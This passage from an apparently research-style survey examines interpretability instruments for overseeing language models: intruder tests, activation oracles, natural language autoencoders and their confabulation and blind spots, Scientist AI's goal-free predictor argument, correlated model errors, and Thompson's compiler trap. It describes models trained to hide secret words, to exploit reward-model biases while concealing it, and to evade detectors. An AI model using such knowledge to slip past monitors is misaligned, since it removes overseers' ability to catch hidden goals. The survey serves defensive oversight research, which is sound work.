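Heap and colleagues' main conclusion about random models probably stands despite these findings. Their study relied mainly on fuzzing, the score that was unreliable under every change, but they averaged over 100 latents at a time and got similar results with detection.

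### Testing a latent without a label

A low score can result from the explainer writing a poor label. One latent from the trained Pythia-6.9B fires on names such as "Procter & Gamble", and all five of its published examples refer to that company. The explainer labeled it as responding to fragments of words, and that label scored only 0.713. A better label might have scored much higher.

Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by leaving out the label. In their intruder test, the judge sees five short texts and has to find the intruder, the only one that doesn't activate the latent. Each text has marked tokens, which are chosen at random in the intruder. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If the judge does much better, the activating texts must have something recognisable in common, whether or not anyone can put it into words.

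The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 latents from a small language model. They were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same latents correlated with the human scores at 0.83. A weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 27% of the time, so the result depends on the judge's ability.

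A version that needs less compute replaces the judge with a small model that turns texts into vectors, and measures whether texts that activate a latent lie closer to each other than to texts that don't. Its scores correlated with the human intruder scores at 0.78, but only after further training on about 300 latents. Paulo and Belrose had selected those latents for their high fuzzing and detection scores, so labels still influenced the test indirectly.

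They also found that human scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, both of which use labels. Van der Ben and colleagues found detection scores steadier, so the more reproducible score may not be the one that better matches human judgement. However, the two studies used different models and texts, and neither tested both reproducibility and agreement with human judgement.

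An overseer can use the intruder test to check whether a latent has a recognisable pattern, but somebody still has to label the pattern before anyone can use the latent in an audit. The test probably wouldn't solve the problem with random models either, because four texts with "record" marked in each would make the intruder easy to find whether or not the model had learned anything.

### Predicting a latent and explaining its role

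A high label score is evidence that a given judge can use the label to predict a latent's activations on texts like those in the test, but not that the target model uses the latent in the way the label suggests. For example, a latent labelled "the user is upset" might fire on exactly the right messages, and the label would get the same score even if the model used the latent only to choose a shorter reply, or didn't use it at all. Paulo and Belrose describe this kind of scoring as "entirely correlational".

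Testing the latent's role requires an intervention. Researchers can amplify the latent, record how the model's output changes, and check whether a judge can predict the change from the label. Some also base labels on these effects instead of on the texts that activate the latent. Such tests are harder to run on millions of latents.

A more demanding test would replace a latent's real activations with those a language model predicts from its label, then let the target model continue running. If the labels captured everything that mattered about the latents, the target model would perform almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this had "mostly negative results".

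## Language models that describe activations in prose

A label describes one latent, but dozens of latents may be active at once, and a list of their labels doesn't explain what the model is doing. Some researchers instead train a language model to take in a whole activation and describe it in words. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question, and a second network tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both are easy to use because an overseer only has to read the output, but the output is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong.

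### Oracles that answer questions

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave it prompts containing a question and some placeholder tokens. At an early layer, a program adds an activation from the target model to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × (v / ‖v‖)

Here h is the oracle's own activation, v is the target model's, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 2), then h has length 5 and h′ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The added vector always has the same length as h, so only the direction of v matters.

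The oracle then learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are conversations in which the target model had instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about those instructions. Others are existing classification tasks turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest are passages of ordinary text, where the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The researchers can find the right answers to all of these in a text or a dataset, but they have no such answers for the questions an overseer cares about most, such as whether a model is hiding a goal, so they have to hope that the skill carries over.

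The oracle works to some extent on models whose activations it never saw in training. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on activations from an original model, then tested it on versions that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a model that followed instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle did better than the earlier method on both tests, but an auditor using it to find the secret word would still get a wrong answer about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses because it isn't trained to express doubt.

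### From an activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders don't need labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them in May 2026 and trained them for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and outputs a vector. Training tries to minimise

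loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the fraction explained would be 0.7.

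Both networks begin as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Without preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never met an activation where a token should be. The researchers therefore give both networks a warm start:

1. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token.
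2. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be tracking at that point in the text.
3. They train the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same text as the model it describes but never receives the activation, so its summaries are guesses about that model's processing. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained is about 0.3–0.4.

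The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Descriptions that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write similar ones. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the verbalizer's descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its warm-start version. The fraction of variance explained rises to 0.6–0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

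Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the loss requires the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The readable English comes from the warm start and the penalty, and without them the two networks could reduce the loss using any code they shared.

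The descriptions do become more informative during training. On five tests where the researchers knew something the activation should contain, scores generally rose, although on one test the gain was only from 83% to 86%. Anthropic has used the tool in audits before releasing models, partly to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. For this sort of open-ended search, a description has an advantage over an oracle's answer because the question put to an oracle can suggest an answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible account based on that suggestion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10 points.

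### Can the reconstructor check the text?

Checking these descriptions is a little like checking a factorisation. An untrusted network, the verbalizer, proposes a description, and a separate procedure tests it against the activation. Anyone with the reconstructor can repeat the test. A small error shows that this reconstructor can get close to the activation from that description, however the verbalizer produced it.

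An overseer wants to know whether the sentences in the description are true. For a small reconstruction error to show that they are, the reconstructor must interpret words in their ordinary sense, and false claims must reliably increase the error. The reconstructor is itself a trained language model, so researchers have to test experimentally whether these conditions hold.

Tests of whether the words in the descriptions carry their ordinary meaning are encouraging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the gap did not widen during training. If the two networks had been passing information through peculiarities of wording, these changes should have destroyed it. Condensing a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions,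 reduced the variance explained much more, but those edits also remove information.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, draft dated October 2026) reports much the same for a released autoencoder for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. A language model not involved in the training rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning. The median rewrite moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as swapping in the description of a different conversation did. Shuffling the words of a description moved it 15.2% as far. But about one rewrite in twenty moved it by more than 25%, and nothing in the text showed which ones would. The rewriting model also came from the same family as the autoencoder, so the two may share some conventions.

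Whether a false claim increases the reconstruction error is much more doubtful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to split descriptions into separate claims and compare each one with the text that the target model had been reading. They then deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on a related subject hurt more than deleting an irrelevant one. But these differences were noisy averages, and on a single transcript the reconstruction error was only weak evidence of whether a particular claim was true. The reconstructor therefore can't verify individual claims the way a proof kernel verifies theorems.

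The reconstructor can also be used to test a claim by intervening on the target model. In one experiment, the target model was writing a couplet that it planned to end with "rabbit", and the researchers edited the description of its activation to mention a mouse. They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This change is better evidence for the claim than a low reconstruction error, because it depends on what the target model does next. However, replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme, so the reconstruction may have lost something the model needed.

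### Confabulation

Many of the false claims are close to the truth. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the description included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that reappeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. They therefore advise users to look for repeated themes and to be sceptical of details.

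The rate of false claims stayed substantial and roughly constant throughout training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used another language model to judge claims from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The text the target model had read contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. One text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names, including Tracy Ellzell.

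These percentages somewhat overstate the problem. Descriptions often include predictions of upcoming text, and a description may report the model's prediction correctly even if nothing in the text so far supports it. The judge could also be wrong. But even at a much lower rate, it would be unsafe to act on a single sentence of a description.

Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on three open models. As reconstruction improved, a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing got worse, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, using a different judge on Claude models, had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training. Neither team found that training reduces confabulation, and whether it increases confabulation may depend on the model or the measurement.

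The descriptions were still useful. A judge who saw only a description from one of the released autoencoders picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The singer example suggests how a description can be both informative and wrong. An invented name still indicates to the reconstructor that the sentence is giving somebody's real name, which may be most of what it needs to rebuild the activation. Training rewards a useful hint whether or not it is true.

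Denamganaï describes an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner that shows how weakly reconstruction depends on whether the descriptions are true. They changed only the warm-start texts, so that one autoencoder began by making implausible claims. After training, its descriptions were very different from the standard autoencoder's, but it explained almost as much of the variance (0.68, against 0.70). A language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% of the standard autoencoder's. Training had lowered the standard autoencoder's figure from 21%.

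### Recognising an activation and telling truth from falsehood

During training, an autoencoder has to produce text from which the right activation can be reconstructed, but it never has to reject a false description. The text might therefore be enough to identify the activation without showing which of two competing statements about it is true. Denamganaï set out to measure this gap directly.

The experiment uses the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor. The reconstructor scores a candidate description by rebuilding an activation from the text and measuring its cosine similarity to the real one. Denamganaï first compared the verbalizer's own description of each of 40 conversations with descriptions of eight other conversations. The correct description scored higher in all 320 comparisons.

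The next test used harder rivals, which a language model made by rewriting each description so that one claim became false and nearly everything else stayed the same. In one case, a user's question about trademark compliance became one about copyright compliance. Denamganaï kept only the rivals that a second check confirmed had changed in meaning, which left 35 conversations. The original description now won 60.2% of the comparisons, where guessing would win 50%. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval ran from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with both guessing and a modest ability to detect falsehood.

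Geometry explains why the reconstructor does so badly. Its rebuilt activation was typically about 22 degrees from the true one. Changing a single token moved the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. By Pythagoras' theorem, which is accurate enough for angles this small, the new error is about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for a false rival was also 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for another conversation's description. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, far more than a false description in almost the same words did.

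The original won 60.2% of comparisons against false rivals, but only 48% to 51% when Denamganaï swapped single words mechanically, without making sure that the claim became false. Denamganaï had predicted the opposite. The difference shows a faint signal, but one too small for an overseer to use.

The experiment covers one autoencoder and reads one token near the end of each conversation. It tests only claims that an overseer could check by reading the transcript, but an overseer needs the instrument for claims about what the model plans or believes. Denamganaï points out that the reconstructor might do better or worse on those claims. The draft describes transcript claims as the easy case. This seems plausible, but an activation may represent a plan more strongly than it represents whether the user said "trademark" or "copyright".

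The experiment also assumes that the verbalizer's original description is true. Lek and colleagues examined a released autoencoder for the same model and judged 93% of its claims to be unsupported or contradicted. If the verbalizer had invented a detail, changing it would replace one false claim with another, leaving no true claim for any method to identify. Such pairs would pull the result towards 50%, so the 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor can do when one of the descriptions is correct.

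Denamganaï also presents the reconstructor as the most favourable judge possible, because it was trained alongside the verbalizer and its output can be compared with the real activation. But cosine similarity may be a poor way to score that output. In a separate test, a small probe on the reconstructor's output distinguished original descriptions from superficially altered ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for cosine similarity. The output may also contain information about the changed claim in the false rivals that cosine similarity misses, but nobody has yet tried the probe on them.

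### Blind spots in oracles

Besides confabulating, an interpretability instrument can learn to leave out information that is present in the activations. An auditor who suspects a particular model might train an oracle on that model's activations, expecting it to become better at reading them. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that this training can make the oracle worse at reading them.

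They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained oracles on activations from these copies, using the same questions for every oracle. The clearest results came from copies that had trained only on the secret-word game and gave helpful hints:

| Oracle's training activations came from | Exact word recovered |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
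| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

Which word an oracle missed depended on its training. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle from the "leaf" copy tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. When the copies refused to discuss their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller, but an oracle trained on the same word still had no reliable advantage.

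A probe on the oracle's internal activations could still be used to identify which of the five words the target model was hiding. The probe may only have distinguished the copy, however, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge for their probes on the target models. Removing the oracle's learned changes in a few middle layers made it more likely to give the right word, which is stronger evidence that the information was still in the oracle. Training seems to have altered how the oracle turned that information into an answer.

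The oracle probably learned to ignore the hidden word because the word left a trace in nearly all the training activations but was never the answer to a training question. If so, an oracle could also miss a goal that influences everything a model does, since that goal would be present throughout the model's activations too. A natural language autoencoder could miss such a goal because its reconstructor can add any component that all activations share, even if the text doesn't mention it, so the verbalizer gets no reward for reporting it. The experiment used one small model with artificial secrets and didn't test autoencoders, so it is still unknown how common these blind spots are.

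### Can an oracle's confidence be trusted?

Frequent errors would matter less if an overseer could tell which answers to doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of assigning a confidence level to an oracle's answer. It tested four oracles, for models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle.

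A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The calibration error in this table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The AUROC here measures how well the confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Each cell gives the range across the four oracles:

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
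|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability of "very high" among five fixed labels | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Scoring each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

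An oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appears works much better. In one example where the secret word was "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement across the repeated answers was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

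Scoring a list of candidate words was the most accurate method by a wide margin. When an oracle answers freely, it often writes a generic word such as "secret" or "password". In those cases, scoring the candidates still found the right word between a third and a half of the time, so the oracle had evidently extracted more information from the activation than its answer contained.

This method needs a list that contains the truth, as every list in these tests did. It always picks an answer from the list, so an auditor whose list omits the model's real goal will get a wrong answer, possibly with high confidence. Torrielli and colleagues recognise that searching for an unknown goal is the most important case and the hardest. In that case, they suggest using agreement or the answer's probability to decide which answers to investigate first.

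An oracle can be well calibrated on ordinary errors and still have blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their specialist oracles often remained confident while giving the wrong word. Twenty samples from one oracle can all omit the same thing, so comparing oracles trained on different models would be a better test. In the secret-word experiments, the oracle trained on the original model was usually the one to believe.

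### Training that penalises false accounts

These faults come largely from objectives that never mention truth, so several proposals change the objective. Denamganaï suggests training autoencoders against closely matched false accounts, like the rivals in the experiment. One standard loss for such a contest is

loss = max(0, m − s(true) + s(false))

where s is the score that a judge gives to an account after reading the description, s(false) is the highest score among the false accounts, and m is the lead that the true account should have. With m = 0.1 and scores of 0.90 and 0.89, the loss is 0.09. It reaches zero once the true account leads by at least 0.1. Training would then reward the verbalizer for including the details that rule out the rivals.

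Nobody has reported results from this yet, and they will depend heavily on where the false accounts come from. If one language model wrote them all, the networks might learn to recognise its style, much as a probe can learn to recognise punctuation. Training also requires knowing which account is true. That is easy for claims about the transcript, but trustworthy labels for claims about a plan or a belief are scarce, as they are for deception probes.

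Denamganaï proposes creating the internal state deliberately, by shifting a model's activations in a known direction while leaving the transcript unchanged. Anyone reading only the transcript would then have to guess the state, so an instrument that did better than guessing would have to be using the activations. Researchers would also need independent evidence that the shift had produced the intended state. An instrument that works on artificial states might still fail on ones that arise naturally.

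Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, Flow-NLA, to address a weakness in reconstruction that is unrelated to wording. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right still average to zero, so the best single guess has the same expected error as before. The ordinary reward therefore gives the verbalizer no credit for this information. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards text that helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" shows that the activation points right.

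With this reward, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was lower on all three models that Lek and colleagues trained: 72% instead of 84% on Qwen2.5-7B, 61% instead of 78% on Gemma-3-12B, and 73% instead of 81% on Apertus-v1.5-8B. The descriptions stayed about as useful. The improvement is worthwhile and requires no labels, but most of the claims still lack support. Lek and colleagues note that their reward, too, measures how well the text predicts the activation, so it can still favour a false statement that improves the prediction.

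## Which instruments act as agents, and which share an origin with the target model

The false details in a verbalizer's descriptions and the blind spots of an oracle can arise without any intent to mislead. But if an instrument had goals of its own, something else would have to oversee it, and the regress of overseers would start again. Interpretability tools are appealing largely because they aren't supposed to be agents. This is plainly true of some tools and much less certain for others.

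### Degrees of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree and divide it into three parts: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some states of the world over others), and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). They argue that people are at serious risk of losing control of an AI system only if it has all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

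A linear probe has very little agency. Its knowledge consists of a few thousand numbers, it can't reason, and it can only return a score. Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness so broadly that a classifier has a preference if it puts twice as much weight on one class as on the other. By that standard, a deception probe has a preference if its developer weighted missed lies more heavily than false alarms. But the developer chose this preference openly, and its only effect is to make the probe's scores somewhat higher.

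Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are much larger, but each reading is still one fixed calculation, so these instruments can't try out a plan, see what happens and try another, whatever weights training produces. However, the model they read may well be an agent, and in experiments, researchers have trained target models to evade detection by such instruments.

A verbalizer is harder to classify. It is a language model that samples its description one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Over several hundred tokens it could follow a line of reasoning, as a chatbot can. It keeps no memory once the description ends, so it can't carry a plan from one activation to the next unless somebody feeds the old text back in. Random sampling means it can describe the same activation in different ways, but that doesn't make it an agent, because a random process doesn't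 need goals.

An auditing agent is an agent in the ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it tools for questioning a suspect model, reading its activations with a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, and searching its training data. The agent decides which tool to use, forms and tests hypotheses, and stops when it submits a report. Its choices affect what people learn. When these agents could search all the training data, they mostly looked in the later stages, apparently because they expected the misbehaviour to originate there, but the documents that explained it were in the data from the first stage.

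Bengio and colleagues point out that people can turn a predictor without goals into an agent just by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and feeding the results back. An auditing agent has much the same structure. A probe's score is therefore less neutral than it looks if an agent chose which texts it scored and which scores to report. To avoid this, an overseer can choose the texts by a fixed rule and look at all the scores.

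### Can training guarantee a predictor without goals?

The design of a verbalizer or an oracle doesn't rule out goals, so a claim that it has none must rest on how it was trained. Bengio and colleagues make such an argument in detail for a proposed system, Scientist AI. One part generates explanations of observed data, and another estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system starts afresh on every question, so it has no memory in which to carry a goal from one question to the next. It is trained to fit a fixed dataset and is never rewarded for anything that happens in the world afterwards. In the ideal case, each question has only one correct probability, so the system has no freedom to adjust its answer to influence the reader.

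The main objection is that training tests a network's outputs, not the process that produces them. A transcoder can match every training output while using the wrong input. Similarly, a network might predict well because accurate predictions serve some other goal, and its answers would look honest until that goal favoured a dishonest answer. An inner optimizer is a part of a network that searches for ways to achieve its own goal. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, also raises the worry that an accurate predictor could have hidden goals.

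An instrument that starts afresh on each question can still act as an agent, because a goal can be built into its weights. A chess program that remembers no earlier moves still plays to win. The argument from a single correct answer applies only to a perfectly trained network, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that real training falls short of that.

Their reply relies partly on the system's bias towards short explanations. Each extra bit of description halves an explanation's initial probability, so just ten bits of hidden instructions would divide it by 1,024. This helps less if the explanation already contains a good model of scheming people, because using that model may take only a few more bits. The argument also concerns which explanations the ideal system would assign high probability to, whereas the worry is about which networks training actually finds. Bengio and colleagues say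 that this threat needs more research.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to put a limit on the risk. In simplified notation, their result is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups with about the same training loss, R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, when predictors are drawn from the random distribution that training starts from. C is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is 100 million, the limit rises to one in ten.

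They prove the inequality under stated assumptions, but give only plausibility arguments that R and C are small. They argue that R is small because the harms they consider require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which would rarely happen by chance. They argue that C is small because training has no signal that favours harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The case for C seems weaker. Among networks that predict equally well, training may reach some kinds much more easily than others, and if those kinds happen to pursue goals, C could be large even though nothing rewarded the harm.

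Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network may have beliefs it can't express in words. They say the remaining concern is an inner optimizer that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Their result does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power. This matters for interpretability because a verbalizer proven to have no goals could still invent most of its details.

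Today's verbalizers and oracles don't meet the proposal's conditions anyway. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to train their long-term system from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people and please its users may have picked up human-like drives. A verbalizer starts as such a model. But its later training rewards it only for helping to rebuild activations, not for what readers do with its descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that verbalizers may therefore report honestly even when the target model would not. This is plausible, and the known faults of verbalizers look like ordinary errors. However, they infer what a network does from what its training rewards, so the same objection applies.

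### Where each instrument comes from

An instrument can be free of goals and still be a poor witness because it is too closely related to the model it reads. The table treats agency and origin separately:

| Instrument | What it does when someone uses it | Where its learned weights come from |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | One fixed calculation | Fitted to the target's activations and a set of labels |
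| Sparse autoencoder or transcoder | One fixed calculation | Random numbers, then fitted to the target's activations |
| Reconstructor | One fixed calculation | The early layers of a copy of the target |
| Verbalizer | Writes a description token by token | A copy of the target |
| Activation oracle | Writes an answer token by token | A copy of the target, or of the model it came from |
| Auditing agent | Plans, chooses tools and writes a report | Another language model, often from the same company |

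The reconstructor does not plan, but it is closely related to the target model. An auditing agent plans a great deal, but it doesn't have to be related to the target, since an overseer could build it from another company's model.

Starting the verbalizer as a copy of the target model has advantages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed biases in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training). Further training had taught this version to exploit those biases and conceal that it did so. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes mentioned the study, although none of the texts in its own training did.

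This result leaves some doubt about whether the information came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights, because the verbalizer was a copy of the target model and inherited its memory of the documents. The difference hardly matters for the audit, since the memory was the target model's own. But it matters a lot if an overseer wants to know what the model was representing at a particular word. Karvonen and colleagues largely avoided this problem with their secret-word models, because their oracle started from the original model and was not trained on the secrets. Apart from lucky guesses, its correct answers had to come from the activations.

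### Shared mistakes

Checking one instrument with another is most useful when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, only 1% of false claims get past both. If the second check misses 60% of the claims the first misses, 6% get past both.

The parts of a natural language autoencoder can share mistakes for several reasons. If the target model barely distinguishes trademarks from copyright, the verbalizer and reconstructor, which start as copies of it, will probably have the same weakness. The verbalizer may then use the wrong word, and the reconstructor may still rebuild the activation well. The autoencoder can also pick up habits from the language model that writes the warm-start summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's style, short paragraphs with topic headings, persisted throughout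 later training. A habit of leaving something out could also persist, and would be much harder to notice.

The people who evaluate these instruments often rely on related models too. In the audit of the Haiku model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated and Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs. This brought in judgement from outside the Claude family, but because they tuned the grader on those reports, its agreement with them there doesn't show how well it would agree on new ones.

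*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did models with the same architecture in the larger collection, where the architecture was known. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

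Some of this agreement has causes other than a shared origin. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will tend to agree on an answer that counts as a mistake. But models from different companies can also be unexpectedly similar. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

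Shared errors also affect grading, because a model grading another model's answers will accept any mistake it would make itself. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how similar the models' mistakes are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Using models from several companies still doesn't ensure independent errors, but neither study tested descriptions of activations, so the size of the problem for interpretability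 remains unknown.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Software engineers have faced a similar problem with compilers. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so developers use the old executable to build the new one. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson described how an attacker could exploit this. Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, recounts the attack, which had three steps:

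1. Thompson changed the source code of the Unix C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret way in.
2. He also made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler.
3. After compiling this version, he could delete both changes from the source code.

The source code was then clean, but the corrupt executable produced another corrupt compiler every time it compiled that source. Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, and nobody there detected it. Reading a verbalizer's code gives just as little assurance, because the verbalizer's behaviour depends on weights it inherited. Training a new verbalizer from the same starting model might reproduce an inherited fault, much as recompiling reproduced Thompson's corrupt compiler.

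Wheeler showed how to detect the attack with a second compiler. Suppose a supplier says that a compiler's executable came from compiling its published source code with that same compiler. The tester compiles the source with a different compiler, trusted not to contain the same trap. The resulting intermediate compiler will probably differ from the suspect in its machine code, but it should behave as the source specifies. The tester then uses it to compile the source again. If the supplier's claim is true, and compiling always gives the same result from the same input, this second result should match the suspect executable bit for bit. If the suspect contains a trap that isn't in the source, the two will differ.

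Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate trap, which the test exposed. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source, so people still have to read the source. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt the suspect compiler and every test that anyone ran on it.

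Wheeler's test doesn't need the two compilers' errors to be fully independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently, but Wheeler says this doesn't invalidate his test. That seems right, because the compilers can share many ordinary bugs as long as the trusted one compiles this source correctly and doesn't insert the same trap.

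Overseers could borrow part of this idea by training a second verbalizer from another company's model to read the same activations. If both verbalizers reported a plan to deceive the user, a quirk of one model family would be a less likely explanation. But Wheeler's test relies on the source code and the rules of the programming language to specify what a compiler must do, so two correct compilers must lead to the same result. No such specification exists for the description of an activation. One verbalizer might write "planning a rhyme with *rabbit*" and another "a humorous poem about an animal", and both could be right, so disagreement doesn't prove that either is faulty. The verbalizers might also agree only because both learned the same mistake.

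Comparing the results is also much harder. Wheeler stresses the value of an exact match because checking whether two files are identical is trivial, whereas no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs do the same thing. Two descriptions will almost never match word for word, so someone has to judge whether they mean the same thing. At large scale, that judge will probably be another language model, which may make some of the same mistakes as the verbalizers it compares.

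## Proofs that use an interpretation without trusting it

When two verbalizers describe the same activation differently, somebody has to judge which description is right. Some researchers avoid this problem by using an explanation only to guide a mathematical proof, which is the closest interpretability has come to a proof kernel. The proof concerns something easy to define, such as how often a model answers correctly, and people can check it without deciding whether the explanation is true.

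### A bound that survives a wrong explanation

Anyone can find a small model's exact accuracy by running it on every possible input and counting the right answers. The record of that run is a proof, but a very long one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that the accuracy is at least some number. Let θ be the model's weights, E an explanation of how the model works, and V the program that calculates the number. The requirement is

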